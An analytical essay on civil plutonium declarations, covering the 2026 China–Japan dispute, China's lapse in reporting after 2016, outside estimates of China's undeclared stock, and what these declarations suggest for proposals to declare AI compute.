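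The plutonium figure soon became a standard part of the Chinese case. At the end of March, Chinese media reported that Japan could build 5,500 warheads from its 44.4 tonnes, according to the EurAsian Times' *Japan Could Surpass U.S. & Russia With 5,500 Nuclear Warheads* (2026). In April, China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026) to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York. The paper accuses Japan of stockpiling plutonium far beyond its civilian needs and cites the Japanese government's status report in a footnote. It asks for a timetable to correct the imbalance between supply and demand, and for more frequent IAEA inspections in Japan.

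Chinese defence spokesman Zhang Xiaogang repeated the figure in June, saying that the 44.4 tonnes would allow Japan to make many warheads quickly (China Military Online, *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat*, 2026). In July his colleague Jiang Bin linked the same figure to a "rapid nuclear breakout" (Xinhua, *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"*, 2026). In October Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of China's arms control association, told the Russian agency TASS that Japan, with more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, could in theory make thousands of warheads within tens of days (Mamaev, *В Китае предупредили о возможных ядерных амбициях Токио*, 2026).

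Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa, replied at the conference in New York that Japan allows nuclear energy "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and that its non-nuclear principles do not permit nuclear weapons in the country, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. In the reported remarks, she did not address the tonnage.

Japan could also have answered the estimate of 5,500 warheads, which is roughly its 44.4 tonnes of plutonium divided by the IAEA's 8 kg. Only 8.6 tonnes were in Japan at the end of 2024, enough for about 1,080 warheads by the same arithmetic, and all of it was under IAEA safeguards. The rest was in Britain and France, and as a rule it returns to Japan only as MOX fuel. The Chinese paper also says that Japan "consistently manufactures" plutonium, although Japan separated none in 2024 or 2025.

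The complaint about excess plutonium has more substance. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes and has recently used none, which is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' aim of balancing supply and demand. China is poorly placed to make this complaint, since it has published no figure for its own plutonium for any year after 2016.

### Whether openness exposes a country

The events of 2026 lend some support to the argument that a government that publishes its stock gives its opponents information to use against it. Japan had sponsored the guidelines partly to reassure its neighbours, yet China could quote an exact, official figure that Japan could not dispute, while Japan had no recent Chinese figure to quote in reply. The risk is greatest for a country like Japan, with a large stock and no nuclear weapons. Britain and France each own more than twice as much civil plutonium, but they already have nuclear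 weapons, so nobody needs their civil stocks as evidence that they might want such weapons.

It is less clear that publication did Japan much harm. Japan had declared more than 40 tonnes for every year since 2003, and its stock was larger in 2017 than in 2026. The Chinese campaign began only after the Japanese debate about nuclear weapons had changed. The export bans were part of a wider dispute, and China would probably have imposed them whatever Japan had published about its plutonium. Japan also kept publishing despite the criticism, issuing its next report six days after Jiang's remarks.

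Secrecy would also have given Japan only limited protection. Britain and France would still have declared a combined 38.55 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium, and critics could have attributed all of it to Japan. Because Japan publishes where its plutonium is, readers of China's own paper can see in the footnote that four-fifths of the 44.4 tonnes are in Europe.

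## China's declarations and their end after 2016

China reported no separated civil plutonium in its early declarations. It first declared a stock, of 13.8 kg, for the end of 2010, and this had grown to 40.9 kg by the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. China has published no figure for any later year and has given no public reason for stopping.

### The last figures

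The plutonium almost certainly came from a pilot reprocessing plant in Gansu Province, which started up around 2010. Yuki Kobayashi (2025), in *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings*, a study for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, writes that a series of defects kept the plant from full operation until about 2019. The declared figures fit this account, since about four tonnes of spent fuel would yield 40.9 kg, and the plant had taken some six years to produce that much.

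China reported both figures to the nearest 100 grams, although both were below the 50 kg threshold and the standard form allowed it to enter "less than 50 kg". This was more detail than the guidelines require, but China had opted out of the spent-fuel estimate from the start.

China dated its last note 18 September 2017, and the IAEA circulated it on 18 October as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). Circulars with the same title from 2015 and 2016 reproduce the two previous notes, dated 6 July 2015 and 28 August 2016. The notes were arriving later each year, but even the last came less than nine months after the end of the year it covered. That was no slower than the United States in its faster years, so nobody could have read the delay as a warning that the declarations would end.

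China made its last report in 2017, giving a figure for 2016, although many accounts say that it stopped reporting in 2017. These include The Washington Times (2024) and two speeches by Japanese ambassadors in 2026. The first missing declaration is the one for the end of 2017, which China would normally have sent in the summer or autumn of 2018, and all later ones are missing too. In July 2026 Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, still described China's reporting as suspended.

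### What else was happening

The one-year difference affects which events seem to coincide with the lapse. China was then starting to greatly expand its plutonium programme, and soon afterwards its nuclear arsenal.

The expansion centres on two breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian Province, and on new reprocessing plants in Gansu near the pilot plant. Hui Zhang (2026) gives the dates for the reactors in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*. Kobayashi infers that the first new reprocessing plant has started because its boilers have regularly given off steam since January 2026.

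| Year | Declarations | Civil plutonium programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First separated plutonium, 13.8 kg at the end of the year | Pilot reprocessing plant starts (approximate date) |
| 2015 | Note sent in July | Construction of larger reprocessing plants begins |
| 2017 | Last note, with 40.9 kg for the end of 2016 | Construction of the first breeder begins |
| 2018 | First missing declaration | Russia agrees to supply breeder fuel |
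| 2019 | None | Pilot plant reaches steady operation (approximate date) |
| 2020 | None | Construction of the second breeder begins |
| 2023 | None | First breeder begins trial operation |
| 2026 | None reported by July | First larger reprocessing plant and second breeder probably start |

The growth of China's arsenal became visible even later. In its 2020 report to Congress, the US Department of Defense estimated China's stockpile at in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double within a decade, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. A year later, the department forecast at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kobayashi cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and 600 at the start of 2025.

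China stopped declaring its civil plutonium before most of the developments that commentators now connect with the lapse. In 2018 the pilot plant was still having problems, construction of the first breeder had only just begun, and the arsenal was about a third of its present size. China therefore had little plutonium to hide at the time. The lapse could still be connected to the later developments, since a government knows its own plans years before satellites can photograph the results.

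### Keeping a military option

The most serious suspicion is that China wants to be able to use civil plutonium in weapons and would rather not publish a running total of it. China has a plausible motive. It has never officially declared an end to making plutonium for weapons, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks it did so by about 1990. The panel estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium left, give or take 0.6 tonnes. Kobayashi assumes that a warhead takes 3.5 kg, give or take 0.5 kg. An arsenal of 1,000 warheads would then need:

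1,000 × 3.5 kg = 3.5 tonnes

This is at the top of the panel's range. With 2.9 tonnes, China could have about 830 warheads in all, some 200 more than it has now. It would probably need a new source of plutonium to go well beyond 1,000.

The breeders could produce weapon-grade plutonium. Kobayashi puts the share of plutonium-239 in breeder plutonium at more than 97%, well above the 90% that defines weapon-grade material. Christopher Ford and Thomas Countryman, US assistant secretaries of state under Presidents Trump and Obama respectively, warned about this in a joint preface on Ford's website. According to *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (Ford, 2021), the two reactors could give China another 1,440 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for about 410 warheads at 3.5 kg each. A briefing by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation estimates that civil plants could support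 about 100 extra warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, "if political risks are disregarded".

Those are estimates of what China could do. Ford and Countryman wrote that there was no evidence China intended to divert the plutonium, but they worried that it might choose to later. The Washington Times reports a similar warning from a US Air Force research institute. China sent a declaration in September of the year it started building the first breeder and first missed one the following year, although the newspaper says it stopped reporting in the year construction began.

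In 2025, Kobayashi raised a further reason for suspicion. China added 150 warheads between the start of 2022 and the start of 2024, which Kobayashi calculated should have used up 450 to 600 kg of plutonium, yet the panel's estimate of the Chinese stock did not fall. Kobayashi's possible explanations are out-of-date figures, the margin of error, and the diversion of civil plutonium. But the panel calculates the stock by starting from the 3.2 tonnes it thinks China produced and subtracting only what China used in nuclear tests or lost in production. The estimate therefore includes the plutonium inside warheads and does not fall when China builds more of them, so the unchanged figure is no sign of diversion.

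A declaration also may not have revealed much, because breeder plutonium would not appear among the separated stocks until a plant had reprocessed the fuel. Kobayashi expects China to need considerable time before it can reprocess breeder fuel, which is harder to cut up and dissolve than ordinary fuel. With no spent-fuel estimate to publish, China could have kept declaring its small separated stock for years while weapon-grade plutonium built up inside the reactors.

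A government that wanted to deceive could also have kept declaring low figures, since nobody checks them, whereas China drew attention to itself by stopping. The best counterargument is that a false figure is also risky. Outsiders can see from satellite images whether a reprocessing plant is operating, and they could challenge a declaration that was too low for that activity. Without a declaration, they can only argue about their own estimates.

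China's supply contracts are a further obstacle to military use. Russia has agreed to supply fuel for the breeder's whole working life, and Zhang notes that because the reactors use Russian fuel and technology, China may not use the material they produce for military purposes. Canada supplied the two heavy-water reactors at Qinshan, which could in theory make about 350 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Kobayashi thinks that using this plutonium in weapons would probably be a grave breach of an international agreement and would damage China's credibility.

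It is unclear how far the Russian terms would restrain China. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* argues that enforcement would depend on Moscow, which might never learn of a diversion and might not want to risk its wider nuclear trade with China by objecting. Zhang also thinks China may use domestic fuel for later reloads, which would leave the Russian technology as the only basis for the restriction.

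### Secrecy and a stock about to grow

A more mundane explanation is that China discloses little about its fuel cycle and eventually stopped making an exception for plutonium. It did not announce the start of its second breeder or the construction of its second large reprocessing plant. It also does not publish its uranium enrichment capacity, which has roughly doubled since 2020. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) could estimate that capacity only by examining satellite images and Chinese publications plant by plant. An official or a state company could have stopped supplying the plutonium figure once the programme became larger and commercially more important.

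No document shows that this happened, and a habit of secrecy cannot explain why China stopped declaring its plutonium after about two decades. A single national total also gives competitors almost no useful information. The secrecy about enrichment may itself have a military purpose, because Zhang suspects that the enrichment expansion serves both nuclear power and the growing arsenal. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish general secrecy from a wish to protect the weapons programme.

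China may also have wanted to avoid publishing a number that was about to rise steeply. The first of its larger reprocessing plants can treat 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At 10 kg of plutonium per tonne, it could separate about 2 tonnes annually, nearly 50 times the stock that China last declared. Much of this plutonium would have had no immediate use. The first breeder runs on highly enriched uranium from Russia, under a contract covering its first seven years, and an industry source told Zhang that the second does too. China did not finish a MOX fuel plant until 2024. Accurate declarations would therefore have shown China separating plutonium well before its new reactors needed it, as it accuses Japan of doing.

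This explains why China has stayed silent better than why it stopped declaring. The declaration for the end of 2017 would probably not have shown a jump, since the pilot plant did not run steadily until about 2019. Officials may have expected the stock to grow and decided it was easier to stop at 40.9 kg than at several hundred. But Britain, Japan and Russia have published far larger stocks every year, and none suffered much for it before China's campaign against Japan in 2026.

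### Worsening relations

China's government says openness should depend on the security environment. In its April 2026 national report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that states with different arsenals and different threats will naturally disclose different things, and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". The ministry also complains at length about American missile defence and a revived "Cold War mentality". A government that feels under growing pressure and has fewer warheads than its main rival could well decide to reveal less about anything nuclear.

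China has, however, continued to cooperate on other nuclear matters. The same report lists 30 nuclear facilities that China has offered for IAEA safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had held 39 rounds of consultations with the United States about a nuclear security centre that the two countries set up together. Its relations with Japan broke down only in late 2025, seven years after the first missing declaration. Russia, whose relations with most of the other participants are far worse than China's, has kept filing declarations throughout the war in Ukraine.

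Bad relations are probably a stronger reason for China not to declare now than they were in 2018. If China resumed its declarations, it would have to report a much larger stock while its opponents were looking for evidence of a military build-up. The longer the gap lasts, the more questions the first new figure would raise, whatever the original reason for stopping.

### What Chinese officials have said

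China's national report of April 2026 does not explain the missing declarations. Its 97 paragraphs cover safeguards, export controls, nuclear security and fusion research, but do not mention the plutonium guidelines or China's civil stock. The ministry writes that China practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security" and that states should be open voluntarily, in light of their own conditions, but it is referring to nuclear weapons. China has not publicly extended this principle to civil plutonium, though one could stretch it that far.

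At the conference in New York, China spoke about plutonium only to criticise Japan. On 4 May its ambassador Shen Jian asked delegates to take seriously the imbalance between Japan's production and consumption of sensitive nuclear materials. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026) called for stronger oversight and verification but did not mention China's own reporting. The working paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the conference cites the 191 tonnes of plutonium in Japan's spent fuel, but China has never published a figure of this kind for itself.

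Japan answered the same day by defending its own record, and on 5 May it went further in two committees. Kitano (2026), in *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*, rejected the Chinese paper as full of errors and reminded delegates that "the same state" had ceased to implement the guidelines, causing "a serious lack of transparency". Kaifu (2026), in *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi*, made the same point about "one specific nuclear-weapon state". Neither ambassador named China, but it is the only nuclear-weapon state that fits the description.

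### Whether China broke a commitment

Kobayashi wrote in 2026 that the guidelines "required" the five nuclear-weapon states to report every year, and referred to China's "reporting obligations". These terms are too strong if they mean a legal duty, because the guidelines only state national policy. China's Atomic Energy Law, which came into force in January 2026, requires China to abide by its obligations under international treaties, but the guidelines are not a treaty, so the law does not make reporting a legal duty.

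China's last note supports both a weaker and a stronger reading of its commitment. The Chinese mission in Vienna describes the guidelines as "policies" that the government "has decided to apply", but in the next sentence it sends the figures "in accordance with China's commitment under the Guidelines". The IAEA's Chinese edition of the circular uses *yiwu*, the ordinary word for an obligation, for the agency's own reference to the commitment. This is weak evidence for the stronger reading, because the agency lists English as the original language and a translator probably chose the word.

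Governments can sometimes bind themselves without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and a government that describes its undertaking as a policy can still deny that it had such an intention. Even Japan, which has every reason to make the strongest charge it can, accused China in New York of a lack of transparency, not of breaking the law.

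China did, however, break a political commitment. In 1997 it promised to publish an annual statement of its holdings, and it still called this a commitment in 2017, but it then stopped publishing. Its defence would be stronger if it had announced a change of policy. The guidelines contain no procedure for leaving, but a government that can adopt a policy by diplomatic note can presumably end it the same way. China has sent no such note, so it still counts as one of the nine participants, and other governments have no stated decision to challenge.

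### Why foreign pressure has not worked

Japan has pressed the issue hardest, but it owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium and was itself being criticized when it raised the matter, so other delegations could easily take its remarks as one side of a dispute. Kobayashi recommends that Japan keep raising the issue and win support from countries of the Global South that plan to build reactors. Because direct talks between Japan and China are difficult, Kobayashi also suggests using the regular meetings of the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean nuclear regulators. Those meetings deal with reactor safety, though, and a regulator is unlikely to have the authority to release a figure that the Chinese government has withheld for eight years.

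Other countries showed less interest. UN Transcripts' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) records the speeches on non-proliferation of 4 May. The European Union, speaking for its members, discussed Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, Iran's enriched uranium and North Korea's weapons. Belgium, which adopted the guidelines together with China, concentrated on Iran and North Korea. Neither mentioned the missing declarations. This is understandable, because inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year, and missing declarations of civil plutonium seem minor in comparison. But it means China faces few diplomatic consequences.

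In the United States, Ford and Countryman proposed in 2021 that Washington work with China, Japan and South Korea to prevent industrial-scale reprocessing, and that governments pause their plutonium programmes during the talks. China has since started up a reprocessing plant and two breeder reactors. The proposal asked China for much more than openness, and the United States could offer little in return because it has no commercial reprocessing to pause. The United States also does not set a good example on declarations, since its own for 2019 and 2023 are missing.

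The guidelines give the other participants no way to put pressure on China. Their export rules require formal assurances only from buyers without nuclear weapons, which exempts China, and China's breeders have so far run on uranium. Russia has the most influence over the breeder programme because it supplies the fuel. It signed the seven-year fuel contract in January 2019, after China had already missed a declaration.

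Arms control might offer another route if China were willing to negotiate. China says it is unfair and unrealistic to expect it to join disarmament talks with Russia and the United States at this stage, because their arsenals are much larger. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump's main aim was reportedly a three-way nuclear deal. According to nuclear-news' *China's 'hot and heavy' nuclear surge is worrying Trump* (2026), the summit ended without one, but with a commitment to focus on reducing nuclear risks.

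## How outsiders estimate China's undeclared civil plutonium

Without a Chinese figure, outsiders have to work out how much plutonium China's plants could have separated. The basic calculation fits on one line:

stock = last declared stock + (spent fuel reprocessed per year × 1% × years) − plutonium used in reactors

Spent fuel from light-water reactors is about 1% plutonium. China does not publish how much fuel it reprocesses, so analysts usually use a plant's design capacity instead. They subtract plutonium from the estimate only once it has gone into a working reactor, because the guidelines count fresh MOX fuel as part of the stock.

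China has probably used almost no civil plutonium so far. *China's Civil Nuclear Sector* (Sokolski 2021), a volume of studies for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, includes a chapter by Hui Zhang of Harvard University on the likely users. The first was to be a small experimental breeder reactor near Beijing, but by late 2019 it had run only on highly enriched uranium. Even a full core of mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for it would need only about 150 kg of plutonium.

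China's old declarations provide a test of the method. From 2011 to 2016 its only civil reprocessing plant was the pilot plant in Gansu, with a nominal capacity of 50 tonnes of fuel a year:

50 tonnes × 0.01 × 6 years = 3 tonnes

China declared 40.9 kg, so the method would have given a result more than 70 times too high. According to Zhang's chapter, the plant had worked for the equivalent of about 14 days in those six years. The nominal capacity of 50 tonnes a year is also partly a judgement. The equipment can process 0.4 tonnes a day, or almost 150 tonnes a year, and the nominal capacity assumes that it processes about a third of that.

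### Three accounts of the pilot plant

*China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026) gives the latest estimate, that China may have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes of plutonium by 2026. The estimate is based on a conference report that the pilot plant reached its nominal capacity in 2017, at which it would have separated about 0.5 tonnes a year. Kobayashi thinks the plant did not run stably until about 2019, which removes two years of production, or about a tonne, from the estimate.

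A third account, by Frank von Hippel of Princeton University in Sokolski's volume, gives a much lower figure. He writes that he knew of two unofficial reports about the plant. According to one, it processed 50 to 60 tonnes of fuel a year in 2017 and 2018. According to the other, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation finished reprocessing a total of 50 tonnes, decided to close the plant and turned to building the next one.

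| Pilot plant's history | Plutonium by the end of 2025 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Full output since the start of 2017 | 4.5 tonnes | about 560 |
| Full output since the start of 2019 | 3.5 tonnes | about 440 |
| 50 tonnes of fuel in total, then closure | 0.5 tonnes | about 60 |
| Last declaration, for the end of 2016 | 40.9 kg | about 5 |

It is unclear whether the highest estimate is the best. Gregory Jones, another contributor to the 2021 volume, reports that Zhang and von Hippel both thought at the time that the plant had most likely reprocessed only 50 tonnes in total. Zhang's 2026 article relies on the account in which the plant produced more, but offers no new evidence for it. Kobayashi's date of 2019 comes from an article that Zhang published in 2022, so it is not an independent check.

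### Steam at Jinta

The larger plants are at Jinta, about 100 km from the pilot plant. At full capacity, the first plant would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year from 200 tonnes of fuel.

China has not announced that this plant is running. The main evidence that it is running is steam from a gas-fired boiler house beside it. Reprocessing needs a good deal of heat, for example to dissolve the chopped fuel in nitric acid at about 90°C. In a satellite image from 11 November 2024, Zhang found light plumes above the boiler house's six stacks. An image from 26 January 2026 shows them much more clearly, along with steam over the plant. Zhang combines the images with Chinese accounts and concludes that the plant started by mid-2025, and perhaps in late 2024.

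According to Kobayashi, the regular steam began only in January 2026, but licence restrictions prevented publication of the images that show it. At full output, the plant would have separated about 2 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2025 if it started in late 2024, 1 tonne if it started in mid-2025, and none if it started in January 2026.

Steam is better evidence that the boilers are on than that the plant is separating plutonium, because operators could also need it to heat buildings or test equipment before any spent fuel arrives. Plumes are easiest to see in cold weather, so their absence from a summer image is weak evidence that the boilers are off. Above all, an image cannot show how many tonnes of fuel have gone through the plant. The pilot plant's first six years suggest that a new plant may not reach full capacity quickly.

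The two analysts disagree more sharply about the second plant, which has the same capacity. Zhang thinks it could start soon or may already be running, while Kobayashi expects it to be ready only by the early 2030s. They draw on images taken a day apart in November 2024. Zhang judged the main processing buildings complete, while Kobayashi saw some facilities without roofs. Both could be correct if the roofless facilities were smaller buildings. The images also can't show whether workers have installed equipment under the finished roofs. At the first plant, Kobayashi believes installation began by February 2020, about five years before Zhang's estimated start date.

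The best early evidence for the third plant came from purchasing documents. Zhang found a call for bids for heating equipment in January 2023 and another for liquid-waste tanks due in February 2024, both for a project labelled "R3". Satellite images later showed a processing building under construction. Zhang thinks the plant will probably be another 200-tonne one for ordinary power-reactor fuel, but cannot rule out that it will be for breeder fuel, in which case the 1% rule would not apply.

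### A missing use for the plutonium

China says this plutonium is meant to fuel breeder reactors, mainly the two CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu. In May 2026 Zhang expected the second reactor to run on Chinese MOX fuel. It would need about 5.5 tonnes of MOX a year, containing about 1 tonne of plutonium. The first Jinta plant alone could supply twice that amount.

By November, Zhang had reported that the reactor had probably started up in the autumn on Russian HEU. If so, it does not need the 2 tonnes of plutonium that Zhang's 2021 chapter allowed for a first core, or the 1 tonne a year it allowed after that. The first Jinta plant's surplus at full output would then be 2 tonnes a year instead of 1.

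This evidence is also indirect. Nobody has publicly reported a delivery of Russian fuel for the second reactor. The research group VERTIC analysed thermal images from October 2026 and found them consistent with the second reactor running. But the two reactors discharge their cooling water through the same outlet, so warm water there does not show which one is running.

A later switch to Chinese fuel would not necessarily use up plutonium. Zhang lists two possible domestic supplies. One is a factory in Baotou, which announced in 2022 that it had completed a production line for "medium-enriched uranium" fuel. The other is the MOX plant at Jinta, which may not be running yet. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, gives 2034 as the date for the first pilot batches of MOX from its joint programme with China. If the first Jinta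 reprocessing plant ran at full capacity from 2026 to the end of 2033 and no reactor used its plutonium, China would add 16 tonnes to its stock, more than a third of what Japan owns.

### Comparison with the military stock

The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates China's military plutonium stock at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. If the pilot plant has run at full capacity since 2017, the civil stock passed that amount in late 2022. If the plant closed after reprocessing 50 tonnes of fuel, it produced only about a sixth of that amount. Even a civil stock larger than the military one would not necessarily mean more warheads, because the civil plutonium is reactor-grade.

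Analysts also reconstruct the military figure, multiplying the power of two old production reactors by the days they ran and the plutonium produced per unit of energy. Zhang estimated 1.8 tonnes in 2010, then 2.9 tonnes in IPFM's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, which drew on newly available Chinese sources. Jones prefers a range of 2 to 5 tonnes. If one of the reactors had run at full power until 1990, for instance, it would have made 1.5 tonnes more than Zhang assumed.

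### From civil plutonium to 1,270 warheads

Thomas Cochran and Henry Sokolski made the best-known estimate of how many warheads China's civil programme could support. In a chapter of the 2021 volume, they estimated that China could have 1,270 warheads by 2030, give or take 280. The figure was widely cited. The Washington Times found it in a report by a US Air Force research institute, and Sokolski says in *Chinese Nuclear Weapons and Canada* that the Pentagon's annual report on China cited the study three years in a row.

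The central estimate adds about 1,550 kg of breeder plutonium to the military stock and assumes 3.5 kg per warhead:

(2,900 kg + 1,550 kg) ÷ 3.5 kg = about 1,270 warheads

Only about 440 of these, or a third, require civil plutonium. It would come from the breeders' "blankets", the layers of uranium that surround the core and in which weapon-grade plutonium forms. The total includes no plutonium from the spent fuel of ordinary power reactors, the source of the stock that China used to declare.

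The study's timetable has been fairly accurate so far. It assumed that China could recover blanket plutonium from the first CFR-600 starting in 2024 and from the second starting in 2027. The first joined the grid in early 2024, but in November 2025 Kobayashi noted that its cooling water still stopped occasionally, a sign that it was not yet in full operation. Zhang thinks the second could join the grid in 2027. Moving both start dates back by a year would remove about 270 kg of plutonium from the estimate and reduce the total to about 1,200 warheads.

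A smaller problem is that Cochran and Sokolski credit the experimental breeder with about 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium by 2020, although it had run for the equivalent of only 26 full-power days by the end of 2018, according to Zhang's chapter. The 50 kg would account for about 14 warheads.

China has published no figure for the plutonium output of its large CFR-600 breeder reactors, but outside estimates are reasonably close. Cochran and Sokolski scaled up a calculation for an Indian reactor and got 111 to 173 kg a year for each CFR-600, depending on how much of the blanket China reprocessed. The Institute for Science and International Security used French and Japanese reactors as its models and got 130 to 165 kg.

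#### Fuel grade

Kobayashi argues that plutonium from light-water reactors is poorly suited to weapons, partly because its heat can damage a warhead's other parts. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that China is unlikely to use it, because doing so would affect the design and reliability of its weapons.

This is a good reason not to convert the output of the pilot plant or Jinta directly into a warhead count. Cochran and Sokolski assume 5 kg of reactor-grade plutonium per warhead, so 4.5 tonnes would be enough for 900. But a country with better material available would have little reason to build such warheads. The objection does not affect the 1,270 figure, which counts only weapon-grade plutonium.

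The Institute for Science and International Security says the difficulty of reprocessing breeder fuel, which Kobayashi also raises, applies mainly to fuel from the core. The blanket is lightly irradiated uranium oxide, and China could process most of it in plants built for ordinary spent fuel. The institute estimates that each reactor would discharge more than 30 tonnes of blanket material a year, about 15% of one Jinta plant's capacity.

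#### Russian supply conditions

Article 8 of Russia's 2018 agreement with China bans military use, which is a more serious problem for the estimate. Zhang and von Hippel therefore both excluded breeder plutonium from their weapon projections in the 2021 volume until 2030, when they expected the reactors to switch to Chinese fuel. The same assumption removes nearly all of the 440 extra warheads and brings China's estimated total for 2030 back to roughly 830.

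The agreement refers to only one demonstration reactor, and the Institute for Science and International Security worries that the second may not be covered. Russian fuel in the second reactor would make that gap less important, because Russia's 2000 export regulations also prohibit military use of exported nuclear material and its by-products. Russian fuel leaves China with more unused reactor-grade plutonium, but it also strengthens the legal barrier to using the breeders for weapons, provided that Russia enforces it.

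#### Intent

Cochran and Sokolski calculated what China could do, and wrote that none of it was inevitable. John Plumb, a US assistant secretary of defense, went further in 2023, telling Congress that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons", according to The Washington Times. As a general rule this is wrong, since Japan and Germany built breeders without having nuclear weapons. According to a Pentagon report cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, China has called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project" and placed it under rules for military nuclear facilities. This more specific evidence makes military use more plausible, but it does not show that China has decided on it.

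In 2021 Zhang said it was politically unthinkable that China would return to producing plutonium for weapons, and pointed to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jones answered that political circumstances can change quickly. Zhang had allowed for such a change, writing that American missile defences might lead China to decide it needed more material.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that if the number of warheads keeps rising over the next two years, this would strongly suggest that China is using civil technology for weapons. This test is too sensitive, because the arsenal could grow by 100 warheads a year for several years without any civil plutonium. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and 3.5 tonnes of military plutonium, the top of the panel's range, would be enough for almost 1,170 at 3 kg each. Plutonium for an even larger arsenal might come from an old military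 reactor at Guangyuan. The Institute for Science and International Security sees signs that the reactor may have run in the past decade or could be restarted, and estimates that it could make 160 to 200 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

### How wide the range becomes

These assumptions give China between about 0.5 and 6.5 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2025. The low figure applies if the pilot plant closed after reprocessing 50 tonnes of fuel and the first Jinta plant had not yet separated any plutonium. The high figure applies if the pilot plant had run at full output since 2017 and the first Jinta plant since late 2024. The difference is 750 significant quantities. It grew during 2026, when the pilot plant and two Jinta plants could together have separated anywhere from almost nothing to another 4.5 tonnes.

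Longer projections differ even more. The 2021 volume contains three estimates of how much reactor-grade plutonium China might separate by 2040:

| Analyst | Low (tonnes) | High (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10 | 120 |
| von Hippel and Takubo | 15 | 62 |
| Zhang | 22 | 91 |

Much of the spread comes from an 800-tonne plant that China had been negotiating to buy from France since 2007. Without it, Zhang's upper figure would be about 43 tonnes. Zhang's lower figure is based on the other plants running at half capacity, and it still exceeds the 16.4 tonnes that the planned breeders could use by 2040 in the most favourable case. Outsiders can therefore predict a growing surplus with more confidence than any particular total.

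A new Chinese declaration would help narrow the range, but outsiders could do little to check it. They could reject a figure of 41 kg for the end of 2025 if they were confident that the pilot plant had reprocessed at least 50 tonnes of fuel, but they could not use the satellite images to reject a figure of either 1 tonne or 6 tonnes.

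## What the plutonium declarations teach about declaring AI compute

AI compute is the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models, and the computing capacity those chips provide. Like plutonium, it is expensive to produce, and a large programme needs a lot of it. In 2025 and 2026 several researchers proposed that companies or states declare how much they have. They mostly model their proposals on nuclear agreements backed by inspectors. The plutonium guidelines are a weaker model but easier to copy, because governments could adopt something similar without a treaty or an inspectorate.

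### Who has proposed declarations

The proposal closest to the plutonium guidelines is part of a much stricter plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs and bring most AI chips under monitoring. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that fears superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

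In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline a hypothetical scenario, which they say is not a recommendation. Governments would first track their own hardware and make limited declarations about it. The United States and China would then exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries would voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they have, in a standard format. Limits and inspections would come later. The paper's precedents include IAEA safeguards, the START I missile treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, all of which rest on binding agreements.

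*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compulsory but confidential declarations. Companies that own or use large amounts of compute would declare what they own and what they use it for. Verifiers would then check that the declared uses follow the rules and that the declarations are complete. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the nuclear precedent, in which inspectors check states' declarations of nuclear material on site and use tips from intelligence agencies to look for undeclared facilities.

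*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) takes the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. In the first phase of the proposal, chip producers and sellers would report every transfer of advanced chips to a registry. Allied governments could also share "limited, aggregated information about data centres", which is close to what the plutonium forms provide.

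These plans are far from implementation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, finds that international proposals depend on technology that does not yet work well enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. The survey does not include simple declarations among these technologies, and a government could declare a national total without any of them, starting with its companies' purchase records.

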